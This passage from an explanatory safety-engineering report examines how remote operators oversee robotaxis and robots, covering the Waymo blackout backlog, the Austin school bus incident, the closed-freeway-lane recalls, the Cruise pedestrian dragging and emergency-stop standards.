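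Annual figures can hide such an event. In the illustration, the fleet sends about 13 million requests a year. If the surge lasted one hour a year, only about 0.05% of the year's requests would fall in that hour and the half hour needed to clear the backlog. The company could truthfully report that it answered 99.9% of requests without delay.

The collisions that operators are supposed to prevent may be concentrated in those 90 minutes. If operators prevented 95% of collisions in ordinary hours and none during surges, and half of the demands came during surges, the correct credit would be a 48% success rate.

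### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure linked to a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the company saw no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them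 back to its depots.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

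Firefighters at the substation also had to move a Waymo out of the way, but the backlog probably does not explain that obstruction because they had arrived at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

The same event also overloaded the hotline, which was a second queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

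SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The agency cautions that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout, and that its staff, who were busy, probably didn't record every incident.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Several accounts of the evening, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number in the area.

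The size of the fleet does not explain the backlog. If 70 assistants had been on duty, as in February 2026, and each request had taken a minute, they could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about 12 minutes. But the cars met more than eight dark signals each on average, and the assistants also had to serve other cities. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't tell whether there were too many requests, too few qualified people or a badly managed queue.

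Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, suspected the last of these before Waymo had explained what happened. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately, in order of arrival, would not prioritize them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

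Waymo has made two main changes. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which could shorten the 55 minutes that passed between the surge and the suspension. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often.

The second change should help more, as the effect of halving requests in the illustration suggests. But a safety case can credit the confirmations only if they prevent collisions, and in that case removing them during a blackout removes protection when the streets are most chaotic. Waymo says it introduced them "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment. The change also does nothing for a surge with another cause, such as an earthquake.

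At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo's representatives apologized for the communication failures. They said the company can add remote assistants when requests rise, but did not say how many. They also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. KQED reported that Supervisor Myrna Melgar criticized Waymo's support as adequate for daily operation but not for a disaster. A state law now requires companies like Waymo to connect emergency services with a person within 30 seconds.

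### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo had published both numbers in the ratio two weeks earlier. Like *Advice, not control*, its letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, dated February 17, 2026, reports about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, which is about 43 vehicles per agent. The letter also lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information Waymo considers confidential.

Seventy is the number of agents on duty, though some reports gave it as the number employed. It includes the Event Response Team, which has other duties, so fewer than 70 people may be free to answer ordinary questions. But not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, about 1,200 would be moving at any moment, or 17 for each agent.

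Either ratio could be ample or dangerously low, depending on the request rate, and all seven companies refused to disclose their request rates to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. One of the few public hints is unverified and dates from 2021, when an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly claimed to have intervened around 30 times a day. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile have fallen considerably, answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

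The staffing figures are also out of date. The letter describes a service in six cities, but Waymo had expanded to 15 by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Regulators could instead set a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles. Human Progress (2026) reports that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, and has since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have had about 276 operators. The rule would also have required that many on every quiet night, when almost all of them would have been idle.

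### How much one person can attend to

Queueing formulas assume that people work equally well whether they are busy or idle. Researchers who study the control of several robots start with a similar calculation called fan-out, the number of robots that would keep one person continuously busy. In the illustration, a vehicle needs one minute of the operator's time every two hours, so the fan-out is about 120. During the surge it falls to about 20.

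People perform worse well before they reach that limit. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance declines markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

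In the illustration, the 70% limit gives about 84 vehicles per operator in ordinary hours and 14 during the surge. These figures are rough because redirecting missiles is a different task from answering a query from a car. The experiment resembles a supervisor's work more than that of Waymo's assistants, whose limit probably depends more on how quickly they can understand each new scene.

Too little work is also a problem. An anonymous reviewer of Goodall's paper pointed out that long quiet periods might call for shorter shifts and more breaks. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours at the desk and use software that detects inattention. A company that hires enough people for a blackout will have most of them idle on a normal day, so it needs to keep some staff on call or give them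 other useful work. If its safety case counts on-call staff, it also has to include the time they take to log in.

### What a staffing claim has to state

A safety case that credits remote staff has to state the peak load they can handle, including events in which many vehicles request help at once. For example, it could claim that staff can handle up to 150 requests a minute for three hours, with 180 qualified people at their desks within 10 minutes. A company could test that claim by replaying a recorded surge. A ratio such as one operator for 40 vehicles doesn't specify a peak load. The claim also has to cover what happens above the peak. Zoox, for example, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when necessary. This limits new trips but does not clear cars already in the street, as happened in San Francisco after 5:55 p.m.

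The safety case also needs the distribution of response times, because an average can hide dangerous delays. If operators answer 99 requests in 4 seconds each and take 10 minutes to answer one more, the average is about 10 seconds. For a hazard that allows 20 seconds, the company needs the share of requests answered within 20 seconds, measured under the conditions in which that hazard arises. This share is an upper limit on the credit, since the operator still has to decide correctly.

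Finally, the company has to show that the vehicle is safe while it waits for an answer. Aurora requires that a missing answer should not affect the safety of its trucks. A company that can prove this doesn't need to credit fast answers. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. Whatever its level, a car waiting at a dark intersection can hold up an ambulance, and the safety case has to count that harm too.

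## When do the robot and its remote operator fail together?

One operator for every vehicle could still give little protection, because whatever causes the vehicle's error may also mislead the operator or prevent the call for help. When one cause defeats two safeguards, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure. Process plants deal with this by giving no credit to an alarm that relies on the failed sensor. Remote operators get nearly everything they know about a scene from the robot, so operator and robot can fail together in several ways.

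### What the operator gets from the robot

Suppose the delivery robot is at the curb, a cyclist is approaching in the rain, and the software is so confident the road is clear that it doesn't ask the operator for help. Koopman argues that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations that differ from its training data, and that many robotaxi incidents occur because the vehicle didn't detect that it needed help. He mentions two companies whose robotaxis drove into freshly poured concrete. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 also moved without waiting for remote help.

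If the robot sends a request, the operator may recognize a cyclist the software missed, because people are often better at interpreting poor images. But if water on the robot's lens hides the cyclist completely, the operator can't see the cyclist either.

A hazard can also disappear from the vehicle's view before the operator joins. One of Waymo's recalls of November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A remote operator who joined at that moment would not have seen the officer either.

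Software also selects which camera view to send to the operator, compresses it, and may draw boxes and labels on it. If it has labeled the cyclist as a parked bicycle, the operator has an explanation for the dark shape in the rain, and an operator who has seen thousands of correct labels has little reason to doubt this one.

The robot and operator can also fail together when the robot asks the wrong question, even if the operator answers correctly. An operator who is asked whether the pedestrian signal is green can correctly answer "yes" while a cyclist runs the light. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) uses stop signs to show that context matters. A driver can go after stopping at an ordinary stop sign but has to stay stopped for one on a school bus. If a car only asks whether the object ahead is a stop sign, a correct answer could still lead it to drive past the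 bus.

### From 10% to 46%

Suppose a company tests its operators on dangerous scenes in which the hazard is visible on the screen, and they make the wrong decision 10% of the time. It would be tempting to use 10% as the probability that an intervention fails. But suppose that 40% of the robot's dangerous perception failures either never lead to a request or are invisible to the operator. With $s$ for this share and $e$ for the operator's error rate on the rest, the probability of failure is

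$$s + (1-s)\,e = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

The operator prevents 54 of every 100 collisions instead of 90. The earlier robot had a target of one collision per ten million crossings. It would just meet that target if the operator failed 10% of the time, but a 46% failure rate would mean 4.6 collisions per ten million crossings.

Better operators can't solve this problem. Halving their error rate to 5% would reduce the failure rate only to 43%, and even operators who never made a mistake would fail 40% of the time because of the failures they share with the robot. Halving those shared failures instead would reduce the failure rate to 28%. To justify the 0.1 failure probability that process plants normally use, a company whose operators err 5% of the time would have to show that the robot and the operator share no more than about 5% of the dangerous failures.

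Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of a part's failures that also disable its duplicate. The comparable share for a robot and its remote operator is hard to estimate from a company's log of requests, because the log leaves out every failure that the robot did not report. Engineers would have to search ordinary drives for hazards that the software missed and then check whether an operator could have seen them.

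The formula also assumes that the operator has enough time. If the robot is already moving toward the cyclist, the failure rate will be higher than 46%.

### The school bus in Austin

In the best-documented case of a remote assistant's mistake, the assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus on January 12, 2026. Investigators have not explained the mistake. The facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

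At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before a remote agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

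Most of the intervention chain worked, but the answer was wrong. There are several possible reasons:

- The video may not have shown the lights or the stop arms clearly, although the weather makes this less likely.
- The agent may have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus was letting traffic through.
- The agent may have misunderstood the question, which combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.
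- The agent may have been looking at the wrong vehicle, answered without looking, or pressed the wrong button.

To choose between these, investigators would need to know what was on the agent's screen and for how long. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, so School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added a March 25 case to the investigation, according to the Austin radio station Talk1370.

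Other Waymo cars had passed school buses because of a software fault. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A release in August 2025 introduced the fault, and Waymo linked 12 citations to it. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, nearly two months before the agent's wrong answer. The fix stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of the way, but it would not prevent a car from acting on a wrong answer.

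In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's fix was adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Opening a query does not establish that the fix was inadequate, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The public record doesn't show how many of the later violations followed an answer from a remote agent.

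Whether the agent in Michigan added risk depends on what the car would have done without an answer. The agent caused the violation if the car would have waited until the bus switched off its lights, but only failed to prevent it if the car would have driven on after a while anyway. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do so better than human drivers. Even if that is right, a company that wanted to credit the agents would need to know how often they answer "No" when the signals are on.

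### Can a vehicle reject bad advice?

Waymo, Zoox and Serve all describe machines that can refuse a remote person's advice or commands in some circumstances. Koopman repeats the general claim that the computer rejects bad advice, and adds, "Apparently not for school buses". The Austin case refutes the claim that vehicles always reject unsafe advice, but it doesn't show how often they reject it. That would require counting the unsafe answers vehicles received and how many they rejected.

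A vehicle can check an operator's advice only against its own information. If an operator tells a car to drive into a wall, the car's sensor data will show that the command is wrong. But a car usually requests advice because its information is inconclusive, so that information may be too weak to reveal a wrong answer.

A collision check would also not have blocked the car in Austin unless someone was in its path. In the 2025 recall notice, Waymo argued that the sensors that detect and avoid people kept working while its cars passed school buses. That reduces the risk, but drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may run out from behind one, and the bus would hide that child from the car's sensors until the last moment.

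The car could do better by combining the answer with its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and that agents answer this question wrongly 10% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

A car that followed this rule would stay where it was and send the agent another request. If the software's initial estimate had been 50%, a "No" from the agent would lower it to 10%, still far too high to drive past children. Both results are also optimistic, because they assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the software's uncertainty. If glare on the stop arms caused both, the agent's "No" would be much weaker evidence.

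### Cars on closed freeways

Some hazards may never prompt a robot to ask its remote operator for help. Between April 11 and May 18, 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo reports that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognize. Seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

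Waymo did not state in this report whether any of the cars requested assistance. It attributed the defect to the software failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If a car did not recognize the zone, it had no reason to request help with it, although it could have requested help with something else. If it recognized the zone and entered anyway, it had the information it needed to request help, and the problem was the rule for when to do so.

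A passenger's account suggests that a person could have recognized at least one of these hazards. In May, a Waymo drove through a construction zone with Elliot Slade and his fiancée on board while police chased it. Slade recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If the cameras also captured the signs and lights, a remote operator who had been watching would probably have understood the danger. This is only one passenger's memory, but it suggests that the problem was less a poor view than that nothing prompted an operator to look.

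The June remedy included software that recognizes construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car enters a zone. The added remote assistance could help a car leave sooner but would not stop it from entering.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight more entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi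 rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company stopped commercial freeway rides in every market the same day.

The DMV also cited an incident on November 6, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Anyone watching the car's cameras would have had a good chance of noticing the swerve.

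Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries. On November 19 it recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. The DMV's published reasons do not mention remote assistance. We therefore can't conclude from the entries that remote staff failed, but a company that credited its staff with preventing such entries would have to explain how the staff would learn about them.

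### Making the operator less dependent

Suppose the 40 shared failures in every 100 consist of 25 that the robot never reports, 10 that its cameras cannot see, and 5 that the software crops out or mislabels. The operator also gets 6 of the remaining 60 wrong. The table shows what several remedies could achieve if each worked as described. The figures are invented and assume that an operator can see the unreported hazards once alerted.

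| Remedy | Share of interventions that fail |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Onboard checks that reject half of the wrong answers | 43% |
| Raw video that reveals all 5 cropped or mislabeled hazards | 41.5% |
| Separate sensors that reveal all 10 hazards the cameras miss | 37% |
| Continuous monitoring that notices 15 of the 25 unreported hazards | 32.5% |
| Independent triggers that catch all 25 unreported hazards | 23.5% |
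| Raw video, separate sensors and independent triggers together | 10% |

An independent trigger is a call for help that does not rely on the software that made the mistake. A highway agency's closure schedule, a passenger's emergency button or a call from the police could provide one. Waymo's use of planned closures is one such remedy, but a schedule doesn't include a lane that the police closed five minutes ago. Another car can serve as a trigger too. Twelve of the 13 entries in April and May happened on two days, so if staff had learned of the first one quickly, they might have kept other cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of entries, but its report doesn't give the times between them.

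With continuous monitoring, a person triggers the intervention instead of the car. This could work for closed lanes, because a car that enters one may keep driving there for some time, and an operator who needs several seconds to react could still shorten its time in the lane. The main obstacle is cost. If about 1,200 Waymo cars are moving at any moment, as estimated earlier, and one person watches ten of them, the company needs 120 people monitoring on every shift. It had about 70 remote staff on duty in February. People who watch ten uneventful drives at once will also miss things.

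Separate sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. A second camera next to the first gets the same rain and glare. A thermal camera might still show a cyclist in the rain, and a camera on a traffic light might show what is behind a parked truck.

Raw video removes the software's labels, but it doesn't help with a dirty lens, and more video can leave the operator with too much to take in. As a compromise, the screen could show the unlabeled picture first and add the labels after the operator answers. It could also replay the ten seconds before the request, which might show the officer now hidden by a passing truck. This takes time, so it suits a car that is waiting safely.

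Improving the questions put to remote agents costs less than any new equipment. The Austin prompt could have been two questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, and the car could have stayed stopped unless both answers indicated that it was safe to go. Asking a second agent would help less than it seems, because both agents would see the same picture and wording.

A company would have to re-estimate the failures shared by the robot and its operator after each software release. In August 2025, an ordinary update made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, and an estimate from the month before would have missed that fault.

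## What could remote staff have done in the 2023 Cruise pedestrian dragging?

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The car alerted Cruise's remote staff within seconds, but it began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so the staff could not have prevented the dragging. The woman survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

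Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). A technical annex by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analyzes the car's behavior. Neither document assesses Cruise's safety procedures, and Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the annex is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline, which is the source of the times below.

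### From the first collision to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Contact with remote staff |
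|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is accelerating | None |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | None |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | None |
| −0.25 | The car, at 19.1 mph, sends commands to steer and brake | None |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact | The car sends a 3-second clip "within seconds" |
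| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph | Staff connect to live video and audio within 5 seconds of the impact |
| 5.8 | The software registers wheel slip and begins to slow the car | Connected |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | Connected; no command sent so far |

Cruise had no remote staff watching its cars continuously, but someone watching this one might have prevented it from hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had braked when she entered its lane, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. A remote driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 0.7 seconds, over a link with a half-second round trip, would have braked almost a second before she entered the lane.

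The software last recognized the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car's body then hid much of her from its laser sensors, and the software misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to pull out of its lane after a minor collision. The car was already in the curb lane, but a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

The maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended after 20 because the left front wheel was spinning against the woman's legs and the software detected a fault. The car stopped without detecting that someone was underneath it.

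### The step that failed

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona. The first two steps of the intervention chain worked, at least in part. The car detected a collision, although it got the type wrong, and the link carried a clip and then live video to the center.

The third step, an answer in time, failed. The car moved again 0.05 seconds after stopping, which is less than the latency of any remote link in this report, so an answer could not have arrived in time even if the operator had responded instantly. In the formula for the chain, $P(A\mid D,L)$ was zero, and so was the chance of a successful intervention. More staff or better training would not have changed this, because the car was designed to notify people of a collision but not to wait for their answer before moving again.

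After connecting, the staff could still have tried to shorten the dragging. Suppose an operator connected at 5 seconds and needed 3 seconds to understand the scene, and the connection had a half-second round trip. A stop command would have taken effect at 8.5 seconds, 0.3 seconds before the car stopped anyway. If the wheel had not slipped and the car had continued at 7.7 mph, the same command would have stopped it after about 75 of the 100 feet.

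The sources disagree about when the staff connected. In Koopman's timeline, they were connected while the car was still moving, and Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the same. Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report reproduce a message from Cruise's chief operating officer saying that the car moved one or two vehicle lengths "before RA [remote assistance] connection". The message also mentions an "e-stop", which could suggest that a person stopped the car. However, Exponent attributes the stop to the wheel slip, and Cruise told the DMV that remote staff gave no input until after the car stopped. Under either account, the car initiated the movement on its own.

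### What the remote staff knew

A Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote team on October 10 and 12. One operator had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. But one operator described the impact and the other the movement, and the interview notes do not establish that either realized the woman was under the moving car. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise's layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

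There is no sign that the remote staff called 911. A bystander called two minutes after the impact. At 9:37 p.m., emergency responders spoke to a remote operator through the car and asked them to keep it still. This is the first time the remote staff are known to have helped.

Cruise first rated the crash as minor and did not raise it to its most serious category until 11:31 p.m. According to Quinn Emanuel, the first rating relied on the remote team's description of a "minor collision". But the wording in the meeting notes that Luu reproduces is "Detected as a minor collision", which could refer to detection by the software. Either way, a person could not have applied the label in time to cause the pull-over.

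Senior managers did not learn about the dragging from the remote team. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had studied data from the remote session posted that the car had driven forward another one or two car lengths. A company that credits remote staff with limiting harm after a crash would therefore also have to show that those staff call for help and report what they see.

### Disclosures and regulators

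More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise planned to play the full video in those meetings and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection probably kept the DMV and NHTSA from seeing all of it, and the Cruise staff present did not mention the dragging. A NHTSA official asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's director of systems integrity answered "Yes", but did not explain that the car had already moved with her underneath. San Francisco officials, who saw the video uninterrupted that afternoon, noticed the movement and asked about it.

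Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior members of the team knew this was wrong.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that employees had intended to mislead the regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators, so its finding about intent rests mainly on company documents and witnesses.

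NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere. In December, the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions, and Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle.

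Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating by late January 2024. By then, Cruise's chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

### If the car had waited

Suppose the car had stayed where it stopped and asked a remote operator whether it could pull over.

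The operator would have needed to see the woman, or at least have a reason to suspect that she was under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle left camera throughout. The software did not classify them, but an operator watching that feed could have recognized them. The operator might still have missed them, however. A Cruise vice president who showed the full video to the mayor's office said she had not noticed the dragging in it, though the connection was poor. Another employee, who saw the video without interruption, noticed the car moving again but did not recall seeing the dragging.

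The clip of the impact would have helped more, because it showed a person in front of the car. An operator who had seen her there and could no longer find her should have refused to move the car, even without seeing her legs. Koopman proposes a general rule that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous.

An operator might have taken 10 or 20 seconds to watch the clip and check each camera. If the situation was still unclear, the car could have waited for the emergency responders, who arrived within about eight minutes. The downside would have been a blocked curb lane on a 25 mph street. On a freeway, a stationary car might be hit, so a rule to stay stopped would need a different justification there.

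The operator would also have needed the authority to refuse the pullover, without pressure to clear the lane. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. This is a guess about Cruise's motive, but an operator whose manager measures how fast cars get moving would feel the same pressure.

A remote operator who wrongly approved the pullover could have caused the same injuries. If the car had sent the prompt "Minor side impact: OK to pull over?", the wording would have suggested the answer, much as the school bus question in Austin may have confused the agent there. The operator who heard the bumps might have refused, but one who joined late and saw only a stopped car in a quiet lane might have approved. If the remote team did call the crash minor after seeing the video, a wrong approval was a real possibility.

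A more recent collision shows how waiting can work. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a student, who got up and walked to the curb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. Events did not follow this order in San Francisco, but the Waymo case was easier because the student was plainly not under the car.

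### Who earns the credit

If a car stays stopped after every collision until a remote operator lets it move, the stop prevents the dragging even if no operator responds. The company can then credit the stop rather than the operator. The operator's approval can only add danger, as with the delivery robot that always waits at the curb, although approval does let the car clear the lane.

Requiring a remote operator's approval before the car pulls over can be better or worse than letting the software decide. Suppose someone is under the car after each of 100 collisions. If the software wrongly pulls over in 20 of them, it drags 20 people. If the car always waits for an operator, it drags 10 people when operators wrongly approve 10 of the 100 requests, but 30 when they wrongly approve 30, which is worse than the software alone. To claim a benefit, the company needs the operators' error rate in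 these rare scenes. It must also ensure that the hold does not expire, because a car that pulls over after 30 seconds without an answer would still drag the person if every operator were busy.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update. According to NHTSA, Cruise said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. The update would have prevented the dragging with or without the remote staff, so a safety case can't credit them for it. Remote staff control what a car does after a crash only if the car is designed to stay still until they clear it to move.

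## Can a remote or wireless emergency stop count as a safety function?

A wireless emergency stop can count as a safety function, but its reliability rating covers only the equipment between the button and the motors. The rating does not cover whether the operator will press the button in time, so a safety case needs separate evidence for that.

ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. If a company credits a remote stop with lowering risk, then losing the stop raises risk. The stop is therefore a safety function, and the company has to show how reliable it is.

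### Why a stop button cannot replace a guard

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes beside a walkway. ISO 12100 sets the order in which the manufacturer should reduce the risk. The manufacturer first designs the hazard out where it can, for example by making the arm lighter or slower. It then adds safeguards, such as a fence or a light curtain, which stops the arm when a hand breaks a beam. Warnings and instructions come last. The emergency stop is a complementary measure, a category that ISO's draft revision of the standard groups with the safeguards.

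The detailed rules are in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015). It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts to avert or reduce a hazard, and it does not allow the stop to substitute for safeguards. ISO (1996) already called the emergency stop a backup measure.

An emergency stop button works only if someone notices the danger and presses it. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), staff at the sensor maker Sick quote the US standard ANSI B11.19, according to which an emergency stop device "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard". The light curtain, by contrast, detects the hand. If the arm moves at 2 meters per second and a worker needs 0.7 seconds to press the button, the arm travels 1.4 meters before the stop signal starts.

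ISO 13850 sets several other requirements that are hard for a distant operator to meet:

- The stop has to be available at all times and override every other function.
- The machine has to stop without creating new hazards and without further action by anyone.
- The person pressing the button must not have to consider the consequences.
- The stop has to stay in force until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

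The rule about consequences excludes much of what remote operators do with vehicles. If an operator has to judge whether a car is safer stopping in a fast lane or driving on, the company would need evidence that operators judge this correctly. ISO 13850 also exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

An emergency stop also does not count as protection against an unexpected start. A technician who enters a robot's cage should isolate its power, even if a colleague in the control room has pressed the emergency stop.

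### What a wireless stop has to do

Standards committees were long reluctant to accept a wireless button as an emergency stop. Peter Still, who helps maintain IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, explains why in Hoist Magazine. He accepts that the better radio controllers are reliable, but they are portable and run on batteries. They can go out of range, and the controller may be in the operator's pocket when someone else sees the danger. A bystander might also grab a controller lying beside the machine and waste seconds pressing a button that is switched off or belongs to a different machine. The wording of IEC 60204-1 that Still quotes therefore barred manufacturers from marking a wireless stop as an emergency stop.

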